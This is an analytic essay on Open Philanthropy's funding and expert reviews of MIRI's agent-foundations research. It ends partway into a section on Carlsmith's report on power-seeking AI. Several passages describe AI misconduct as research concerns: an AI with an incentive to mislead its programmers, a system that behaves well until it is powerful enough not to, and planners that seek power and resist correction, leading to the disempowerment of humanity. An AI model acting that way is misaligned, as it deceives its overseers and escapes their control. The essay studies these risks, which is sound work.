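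Soares took most of the blame for the failure to communicate with Dewey. Early on, Dewey asked questions such as which specific failure an advanced AI would exhibit if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly. He later thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its research to prevent specific failures, and that he considered choosing research that way a poor way to find useful work. He had also assumed that Dewey understood him. When Dewey wrote up, midway through, what he had learned, Soares found many places where Dewey had understood something very different from what Soares meant. Soares wished he had spent more time having Dewey explain MIRI's views back to him.

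Soares's admissions are specific and believable, but they don't rule out Lewis's explanation, because a researcher can explain a bad idea badly as easily as a good one. A second attempt, with better explanations and a reader who already knew the subject, would be more informative than the first. Lewis said he doubted further write-ups would change his mind. He wanted to see good papers, esteem from others in the field and contact with industry.

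Lewis bet Carl Shulman, who had argued for a larger grant in 2016, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. The bet was on Open Philanthropy's opinion, which is easier to observe than the value of the research. Open Philanthropy announced the larger grant of $3.75 million in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Lewis lost the bet, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money.

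## The 2017 reassessment and the review that changed the grant

When Open Philanthropy made the 2016 grant, it said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research. Its programme officer, Dewey (2017), did so in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, which was on the Effective Altruism Forum by 9 July 2017. Dewey assessed highly reliable agent design (HRAD) as a whole and put rough probabilities on his main judgments. He was undecided about funding more of this research. In October, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million a year for MIRI, two and a half times the previous amount, partly because one expert had praised one of MIRI's results.

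### The case for HRAD in four steps

Dewey and others at Open Philanthropy spent more than 100 hours trying to write out detailed arguments for HRAD, including time in conversation with MIRI and the technical advisers. These did not persuade him or his colleagues, and they did not seem to capture what MIRI's researchers believed. He fell back on a simple version:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
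2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. The designers should therefore start by working out such an account.

Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no account of what it was doing, but he doubted that HRAD would provide one.

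In a comment under Dewey's post, Soares called this a decent summary but changed the third step. He was thinking of small mistakes early in the design that make a system extremely hard to align later. His example was the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, a choice that was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares did not expect an advanced AI to need flawless code. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that didn't work, and that another likely result was one so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. He feared that they would then be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

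This version is easier to believe, but it also brings Soares closer to Dewey's view. If developers will notice most serious flaws before those flaws do harm, they can learn a lot from experience with real systems. The remaining dispute is whether developers can repair a misaligned system without the kind of theory MIRI wanted.

Dewey was also still unsure how much MIRI chose its research problems to prevent particular failures, a point of confusion in their earlier conversations. MIRI answered that it expected particular failures, such as an AI having an incentive to mislead its programmers, but that work on each problem should help with many of them.

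### Whether the theory would apply to real systems

Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%. He knew of no one who had used a complete theory of this kind to design an AI system, or to explain or fix a fault in one. AIXI, the closest example of the theories MIRI wanted, did not seem to have been useful for real systems, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him it inspired their work.

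Dewey also thought a finished theory might be useless in practice. It might need so much computation that engineers could only approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Its concepts might also be the wrong ones. Someone could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about why the network fails. A large part of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would be very different from the machine learning of 2017.

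Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and noted that Bayesian arguments still help justify machine learning methods. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, made a more modest comparison with temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a process that asks for access will eventually get it". Programmers use it because programs that share data often fail by editing it in the wrong order or waiting for each other forever. Temporal logic doesn't describe a whole program, but it helps with one difficult part. Sotala suggested that HRAD might be useful in the same way without becoming the complete theory that Dewey was looking for.

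Dewey said that attempts to apply such theories to existing systems were most likely to make him more optimistic. He suggested AlphaGo, which has to judge a position without calculating every possible continuation and so faces a kind of logical uncertainty. Researchers could try to use HRAD to find out how such a program might fail. Open Philanthropy could have funded this test immediately, and a negative result would also have been useful.

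Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022) still called HRAD one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. In August 2026, readers discussed agent foundations in the comments on Richard Ngo's *What Just Happened? A Retrospective of AI Alignment* (2026). One early contributor, credited with the main result of a paper on cooperation between programs, loved the field as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection to aligning the AI systems now being developed. Another reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and a defender of the field replied that physics and biology must have looked that way too before Newton and Darwin. The contributor's opinion fits Dewey's low estimate, but a single outcome can't show whether 25% was right, and the theory could still matter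 for later systems.

### From 25% to 10%

Dewey's four main estimates were these:

| Judgment | Probability |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems | about 25% |
| Mature HRAD would help significantly, if researchers did little other alignment work | about 20% |
| Teaching AI to reason from human examples is more promising than HRAD | about 75% |
| Mature HRAD would help significantly, given the other research | about 10% |

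He based his views about funding on the last figure. He put question marks after the 25% and the 75% and gave no formula connecting the four figures.

Assuming HRAD can help only where it applies, Dewey's first two figures give it an 80% chance (20% divided by 25%) of helping a good deal if it applies. His pessimism was therefore mostly about whether the theory would fit real systems.

The step from 20% to 10% is harder to reconstruct. If the other approach had a 75% chance of making HRAD unnecessary, whether or not HRAD worked, the result would be 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. But someone can think an approach is more promising without expecting it to succeed. A figure of 10% implies that HRAD would still matter in half of the cases where it would have helped if little other research were done.

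Dewey's 10% also partly reflected deference to MIRI. He considered its researchers thoughtful and dedicated, and their optimism raised the lowest probability he was willing to give. He thought it would be a mistake to put only 1% on their views being closer to the truth than his. Even slight deference can account for much of a probability this small. Suppose Dewey would have given HRAD a 5% chance of helping based on his own arguments and 60% based on MIRI's (both figures are invented). Giving MIRI's opinion a weight of one tenth would raise his estimate to 10.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%).

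### The alternative Dewey preferred

In most machine learning, a system learns to produce some result, such as a high score, and develops its own way of making decisions. Dewey hoped that researchers could train the reasoning itself, by having the system imitate how people reason or by rewarding reasoning that people approve of. Such a system could do something very harmful only through steps that people endorsed. Researchers could also train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and consult people before acting.

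Dewey relied heavily on Christiano's ideas here. Christiano had argued that an AI would need only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill them. If it started anywhere near the right interpretation of what they wanted, it would ask them questions, avoid manipulating them, and learn more from their answers. Dewey also thought that if this approach left dangerous gaps, some would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers could turn to HRAD then. He accepted that some failures would not give this warning, such as those of an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

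He gave three reasons for not going above 75%. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to make safe than formal ones in a system far more powerful than a person. Parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might turn out to be necessary. His arguments were also loose, because researchers had done very little work on the subject.

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, objected in the discussion that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much discussion online. Christiano replied that his own proposals were more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. Dewey added that he found the case for Christiano's work easier to understand. Dai thought that might be because nobody had yet pressed Christiano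 hard on the difficult parts, such as how an AI limited to methods that people approve of could compete with one without that limit. Dai's objection to the 75% is a good one, because critics had already found many of HRAD's weaknesses and Dewey was comparing it with an idea whose weaknesses were still largely unexplored.

### What the lack of advocates shows

Dewey also counted it against HRAD that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it. He expected good basic science to win over at least some outsiders, even those with different tastes, and he expected a theory that applied to systems like those of 2017 to interest the people building them.

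MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing could explain some of the indifference, but Dewey doubted they explained all of it. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately, and some had admired the work on reflection. He would have expected people reacting to MIRI's style to write cruder, more dismissive reviews. Other subjects MIRI had proposed had also attracted much more interest. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley centre Open Philanthropy had funded, were publishing papers on how to specify an AI's values and how to keep it open to correction.

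The comparison with MIRI's other subjects is useful because MIRI was equally unconventional in all of them, but the subjects differed in how familiar they were to AI researchers as well as in merit. One commenter who worked in machine learning noted that techniques for learning human values were already becoming popular in that field, whereas HRAD was "not on people's radar". If most AI researchers had never looked at HRAD, their lack of enthusiasm is very weak evidence about its quality.

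Dewey had found a counterexample to his own argument in MIRI's work on decision theory, which included how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. He was "pretty sure" that this work was a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, mostly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. It had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would expect of such good work, but he kept his high opinion and blamed social dynamics and poor communication.

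Dewey treated HRAD differently because it had no similar group of impressed specialists. That is consistent, but it means his argument depends little on the indifference of AI researchers in general. If a few careful readers can outweigh the silence of a whole profession, the argument depends mostly on who those readers are and what they think. For HRAD they were mainly Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, and Dewey said their assessment was probably his most important evidence on this point.

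Dai pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured it as an approach to alignment, so they might share a blind spot. He named people outside MIRI's staff who could have offered another view, including Stuart Armstrong and Vadim Kosoy. Steinhardt, one of the four, replied that he was quite critical of deep learning. He also couldn't think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. But that doesn't resolve Dai's worry, because Open Philanthropy still had no adviser who had studied both approaches and preferred MIRI's.

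Dewey said he didn't know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind, and that it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

### How much to fund

How much money HRAD should get depended on more than its 10% chance of being useful. Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants to come from getting more people with deep knowledge of both AI and its risks, and HRAD seemed relatively poor at attracting them. But few other funders were likely to pay for it, and MIRI could use more money immediately, whereas most technical safety grants also required a lot of staff time.

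He was excited to support some HRAD research, enough to keep producing evidence, let other researchers come across it, and give people a reasonable chance of finding out if it was more important than it seemed. MIRI was already about the right size for that, so he was ambivalent about using Good Ventures' money to expand its HRAD work.

One reader suspected that Dewey would have found MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as large, and thought that a 10% chance of being essential to a good outcome would justify employing as many suitable people as were available. Another argued that Good Ventures should pursue every decent opportunity in AI safety, because it appeared to be wealthy and good opportunities were scarce. Dewey's estimates don't settle this disagreement, since they would have been compatible with the $500,000 grant of 2016 or with one several times larger.

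### A market in mathematical statements

MIRI's logical induction result changed Open Philanthropy's position. The 2016 reviewers had no written version of the result, but MIRI released *Logical Induction* that September. According to MIRI, two well-known mathematics and computer science blogs, *Shtetl-Optimized* and *The n-Category Café*, had discussed it by October.

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI treated probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 50% must buy or sell its shares at 50 cents. Over time, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if it can compute its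 trades for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents, although only about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader sells one share for each of 100 digits and collects $50. About ten of the statements are true, so the trader pays out about $10 and keeps about $40. The trader can repeat this forever without risking more than a fixed amount, by starting with small stakes and raising them only out of winnings. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor. To become one, it must move its prices towards 10 cents, assuming the digits can't be predicted efficiently.

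The same condition keeps the reasoner's prices consistent with logical relations. If it charges 12 cents for each of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 but only 50 cents for "the digit is odd", a trader can sell one share of each digit for a total of 60 cents, buy the "odd" share for 50, and keep the 10 cents whatever the digit is. If the digit is odd, the trader receives $1 and pays out $1, and if it is even, no share pays anything. Logical induction therefore achieves with one condition what MIRI's two earlier papers had pursued separately. A logical inductor also assigns a positive probability to all the axioms of arithmetic being true together, which Soares had given in 2016 as the natural example missing from *Inductive Coherence*.

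Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the condition. Their algorithm simulates more and more of the possible traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one firm. Every day the algorithm finds prices at which this firm can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change.

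The objection to *Inductive Coherence* about systems that have to stop and act still applies to logical inductors. The rule allows a limited profit, so a logical inductor can set absurd prices for any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues gave no good bounds on how quickly the prices improve, and they called their algorithm's account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

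### One favourable review

On the page for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy said it had received a "very positive review" of the work on logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher who met three criteria:

- they were interested in AI safety
- at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them as an outstanding researcher
- the machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding.

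Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria similarly well and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. The page doesn't include the review.

After the review, Open Philanthropy was still "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", based on the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. One good review would not generally have been enough for it to make such a grant to any laboratory, but this one added to the reasons it already had in 2016.

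How much the review proves depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had approached before finding an enthusiast. The longer a funder looks, the more likely it is to find one, even if the work is poor. As an example, suppose that 30% of suitable researchers would be excited by valuable work and 10% by work without value, and that a donor initially gives the work a 50% chance of being valuable. These numbers are invented:

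| Researchers asked | Probability if the donor knows only that someone was excited | Probability if the donor knows that exactly one was excited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 52% |
| 10 | 60% | 24% |

The donor should become much more optimistic if the first person asked is excited, but more pessimistic than before if it took ten people to find one enthusiast. The calculation treats the reviewers as independent, so it gives too much weight to the nine unimpressed ones if they share a blind spot.

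Open Philanthropy didn't disclose how many people it had asked, or whether it had found this reviewer through a deliberate search. But it reported that its advisers remained sceptical on balance, so readers could see that the new opinion was an exception.

Its conclusion was also modest. A single outstanding researcher who admires the work can't show that it is probably valuable, but can make the possibility harder to dismiss. This matters to a funder that hopes for a few very large successes. It also matters in Dewey's argument, because HRAD now had the kind of impressed specialist it had lacked in July, the kind who had persuaded him that MIRI's decision theory was good.

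The three criteria make it less likely that the reviewer's enthusiasm came from ignorance of machine learning or a lack of ability. But Open Philanthropy presented them along with the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it had set them beforehand, and none of them required the reviewer to be independent of MIRI. A reviewer interested in AI safety can better judge relevance, but may also be more sympathetic to the few people then working on the subject.

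It is also unclear whether the reviewer thought logical induction would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy connected the review with its earlier difficulty judging the technical quality of MIRI's work, which is a question about progress. Dewey's main doubts were about relevance, as were most of the conditions Open Philanthropy had set in 2016 for later support. Open Philanthropy could have asked the reviewer and a sceptical adviser to answer each other in writing, which might have shown readers whether the two disagreed about the theorem or about how people would build advanced AI.

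### Why the grant was so much larger

Open Philanthropy's second reason for the increase was that it worried less about a large grant looking like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. It had recommended several more AI safety grants since 2016, including one of $1,995,425 to the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016, it had chosen $500,000 as a signal of its opinion, but by late 2017 it could give more without sending the same signal. Open Philanthropy did not say how much each reason mattered, so the larger grant can't be credited to the review alone.

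MIRI explained in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), dated 8 November, that $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy chose half because it usually avoided providing more than that share of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily. The increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more if MIRI could spend it well and find matching support.

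| | Per year | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest option considered in 2016 | $1.5 million | 2 years | $3 million |
| Grant made in 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| Grant made in 2017 | $1.25 million | 3 years | $3.75 million |

Good Ventures dated the award to October 2017, about 14 months after the first grant. Its total was larger than the largest option Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

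Open Philanthropy's staff published new suggestions for individual donors after the grant. Dewey included MIRI again but gave no new argument for it, referring readers to the previous year's suggestions and the latest grant page. Beckstead didn't mention the review, but wrote that he was now more impressed with the track records of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, including their ability to attract talented people.

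## Later grants to MIRI and research kept private

Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant partly because an expert admired a result that MIRI had published. A year later, MIRI stopped publishing most of its results. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), released that November, described MIRI's research as "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep a new result inside the organisation unless they decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Open Philanthropy still made two more grants for general support, in 2019 and 2020, and the second was the largest MIRI had ever received.

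### Why MIRI stopped publishing

The policy covered most of MIRI's work, including a research programme it had begun in 2017 alongside Agent Foundations. Most current AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly makes small changes to the system's numerical settings to reduce its errors. The resulting system may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand from the start. Its researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell. Soares described the programme as a new angle on the same problems, and thought that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

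MIRI kept research private partly because an idea for making AI safer might also help someone make it more powerful. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of an idea that would have been safe to share. It has a computer give an upper and a lower limit for each answer, such as 1.414 and 1.415 for the square root of 2, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but which researchers relied on to invent machine learning systems that can. Soares didn't know which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and he thought it could take years to find out.

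He also said the worry was slowing MIRI down. Researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought in case they led somewhere dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the ideas private. Finally, he thought explaining half-formed ideas took a lot of time and did little good. People who had read MIRI's papers still often misunderstood why it had written them.

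This last reason is an odd response to the 2016 review, because Soares had blamed much of the disagreement with Dewey on poor explanation, and MIRI now proposed to explain less. He acknowledged that MIRI would get less useful feedback from researchers elsewhere and that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money. He expected MIRI to feel the full effect of both drawbacks, but thought it could now withstand them because money was less scarce than before.

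### What outsiders could still review

A funder could still have commissioned a confidential review of the new programme, like Dewey and Christiano's reviews of logical induction in 2016. But outsiders could not have checked it, and a reviewer bound to secrecy would have found it hard to ask a colleague about a step they doubted.

MIRI still published some papers, but it warned in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that its public work was generally unrepresentative of its research as a whole. A reviewer who read only the public papers would have judged MIRI on an unrepresentative sample, which is close to what MIRI had complained about in 2016.

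Soares wrote in his announcement that, while working on the new programme, he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns agents that build successors like themselves and need to trust them. The same problem was behind the reflection paper, the submission that reviewers had liked best. Soares said a paper on the solution would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he wasn't spending much time on papers. MIRI also described it as forthcoming in its 2018 fundraiser. A solution might have changed some reviewers' opinion of MIRI's progress, but they would have needed to see the proof.

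MIRI also gave up criticism from reviewers it hadn't paid, such as the 2016 review that found gaps in one of its proofs.

### Grants set by averaged votes

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including funds added in November 2019. This grant supplemented the 2017 grant, which had not yet ended. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750.

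A new body, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, set both amounts. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and MIRI had many supporters in it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, committee members read material the organisations had submitted, met to discuss it, and then each divided a set budget among several grantees. They could also vote to save some of the money for later. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes to get the size of each grant.

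Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority or consensus decisions because it wanted to leave room for individual judgment. Suppose four members would give an organisation $1 million and a fifth would give it $11 million. A majority vote would produce $1 million, but the average is $3 million. One enthusiast can therefore triple a grant, while a single sceptic has less power because nobody can vote for less than zero. This suits a funder that hopes for a few very large successes, but it also makes the size of a grant hard to interpret. MIRI's share depended on the size of the fixed sum the members were dividing and on how much the other organisations needed, so a bigger grant in 2020 doesn't show that anyone had a higher opinion of MIRI's mathematics.

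Open Philanthropy said the committee consisted of its own staff and "trusted outside advisors" who knew the organisations, but it didn't name any of them. It is unclear whether any of the four advisers from 2016 took part, or whether any member could have assessed a proof. Assessing proofs seems not to have been the committee's job, since it also set grants totalling $7.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy explained those amounts in almost the same words it used for MIRI's.

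Open Philanthropy added nothing about the technical merit of MIRI's research on its pages for the 2019 and 2020 grants. On both, it used the same sentence to say that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past write-ups. In those write-ups, it had expressed doubts about the value of MIRI's approach and, in 2017, had said that it found the quality of the research difficult to evaluate. It mentioned no new expert review on either page, though it may have asked for opinions privately. The pages also contain no sign of the more thorough reassessment that, in 2016, it had expected to make after two years.

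| Year | General support for MIRI | Expert opinion Open Philanthropy reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 17 written reviews, mostly sceptical |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | One very positive review, with its advisers still sceptical on balance |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | No new review |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | No new review |

These grants total about $14.6 million, and about 71% of that came from the two grants for which Open Philanthropy reported no new review. The 2020 grant was more than 15 times as large as the grant that followed 17 reviews.

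Open Philanthropy acknowledged this weakness. It had set up the committee partly because it didn't understand these grantees well enough to give them the oversight it thought its large share of their funding called for. It also warned that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. A donor who remembered Dewey's 100 hours could easily have made that mistake about MIRI.

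The oversight problem had also grown. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had limited its support to half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest donor, was now giving three and a half times as much per year as under the 2017 grant, although MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make fundraising harder.

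Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's usual source of funds, supplied $6,243,750 of this, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. MIRI at first credited the other $1.46 million to Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had just become a partner of Open Philanthropy. MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided against the partnership and that other funders had supplied the money. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two specialist teams.

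### The programme that "largely failed"

In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, it published a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it their main work.

Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. But he thought the work had moved too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

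Good Ventures dated its share of the largest grant to February 2020, ten months before this announcement. That doesn't make the grant a mistake, because a funder that backs long shots should expect many of them to fail, and MIRI could spend general support on something else. But MIRI had already admitted its disappointment when the committee set the amount, and a few qualified people could have reviewed the work confidentially. They might also have helped with Soares's question about the cause, since outside reviewers in 2016 had been fairly good at telling a faulty proof from a doubtful theory.

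Donors were still asking about the private work during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, when one commenter asked for a list of recent outputs and what each had cost. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted to be free to try odd projects without justifying each one in full, not because it feared helping AI developers. The employee said donors who wanted a known product should give MIRI less. The employee also called a research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing, but did not say whether it was part of the programme begun in 2017. The bet may have been a good one, but donors who have seen neither the plan nor the results cannot judge that for themselves.

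### MIRI turns to policy, and its mathematicians leave

MIRI had changed direction before, around 2003, when it turned to alignment. Its founders had set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. After the failure announced in 2020, MIRI spent two years looking for another plan and in 2023 settled on policy and communication. It explained in its strategy update that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

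One staff member dissented in the update. They thought research was MIRI's real advantage and wanted it to use its experience with Agent Foundations to support safety standards, together with more experimental work.

By December 2024, MIRI had concluded that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that human extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended research on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024). A year later, it had one team for communication and another for governance, had spent about $7.1 million over the year, and supported only a small amount of alignment research by its own staff (MIRI, 2025). Soares and Yudkowsky had also published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

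The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. More than a month later he still had no funding. A reader of MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, concluding that the researchers would be better off running their own organisation than staying in one that had little hope for their work.

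Research on agent foundations has continued on a smaller scale. *Agent Foundations*, a list of posts on the forum LessWrong, includes a May 2025 post by James Payor about a small result on tiling, a June 2025 paper by Vanessa Kosoy on online learning, and a November 2025 post by Alex Altair on systems that the field might study. Kosoy also wrote the *Optimal Predictors* draft, which received "very mixed" reviews in 2016. But in 2020 the *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised paper, which she wrote with Alex Appel, on what appears to be the same idea. The journal's peer review supports the paper's mathematics but not its relevance to AI risk.

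MIRI has more money now than it did when mathematics was its main work. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports a $10 million gift from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, which is larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of its money. But MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz personally, and he made it after MIRI had turned to advocacy, so it isn't evidence that he or anyone at Coefficient Giving has changed their mind about the papers from 2016.

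### Deep learning and the 2016 verdict

The advisers' strongest claim in 2016 was that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The part about deep learning looks very good ten years later, since the systems that alarmed MIRI in 2023 were neural networks trained by gradient descent. The part about timing is still open, because the 20 years end in 2036. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's own researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI, or 2032, which is four years before that deadline. The mean was 14.6 years, which falls after the deadline, but one answer of 52 years had raised it.

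Even if the whole condition comes true, that doesn't show that the mathematics is useless in that case. The news that advanced AI would come through deep learning should still have made some people more pessimistic, including Dewey, who in 2017 gave the theory about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. Much of that came from the possibility that such AI would be very different from the machine learning of the time. To use invented figures, suppose he gave that possibility a 30% chance, and thought the theory had a 60% chance of applying if it came true and a 10% chance otherwise. His overall estimate would be 25% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), and the news would lower it to 10%. A mathematician at MIRI who thought the theory applied equally well to any kind of AI would have no reason to change their estimate.

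Some critics think MIRI itself has been too slow to change its mind. One commenter on the 2025 fundraiser quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk Magazine*, where she wrote that Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks for years and later admitted the mistake without altering his conclusions. The MIRI employee answered that the type of AI was never central to the argument, because any sufficiently powerful system would be very hard to make safe. This may defend MIRI's warnings, but it does little to answer the advisers' main doubt about the 2016 papers. They questioned whether theories about ideal reasoners and proofs would apply to systems that learn from data, which depends heavily on the type of AI.

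The failure of MIRI's 2017 programme is better evidence against its 2016 position than the success of deep learning alone. Soares had been more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could influence what kind of advanced AI people would build first. The programme tried to do this by finding a replacement for gradient descent, and MIRI gave up on it as its main effort after about three years. The advisers were closer to the truth on this point, at least for MIRI's own attempt.

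His other main disagreement with the advisers, about the chances of aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, is still unresolved. He and Yudkowsky are now so pessimistic that their book predicts everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. If they are right, the advisers were correct to doubt that MIRI's mathematics would be ready in time but too optimistic about the alternatives.

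Whether the mathematics has been useful depends partly on its purpose. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He thought it was valuable because it had made people a little less confused about how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts. By that standard, the MIRI employee who replied to donors thought the Agent Foundations team had been a "slam dunk", with many of its ideas now basic to discussions of agency among people who work on AI. This is one insider's opinion, and it concerns the team's influence on how people talk, while the advisers had asked whether the work would make AI systems safer.

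MIRI's official verdict that alignment research went too slowly doesn't rule out the theorems being useful eventually. Open Philanthropy's pages don't establish whether they will be, either. In 2020, Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons much as before, so it still had doubts when it made its largest grant to MIRI.

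## Published reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

In 2021, Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review an argument instead of a research agenda, in a long report by Joseph Carlsmith, a senior research analyst on its staff, on whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity. The answer affects how much alignment research is worth, because preventing a disaster matters less if the disaster is very unlikely. Most of the reviewers let Open Philanthropy publish their names, unlike the anonymous reviewers in 2016. Open Philanthropy also asked every reviewer for probabilities on the same premises, which it had not done in 2016, so readers can see who disagreed, about what, and by how much.

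### The argument in six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

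Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that a capable planner will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Unlike a melted-down nuclear reactor, a planner with the wrong objective may work against the people trying to correct it.

Carlsmith divided the route to disaster by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the six:

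| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
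| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

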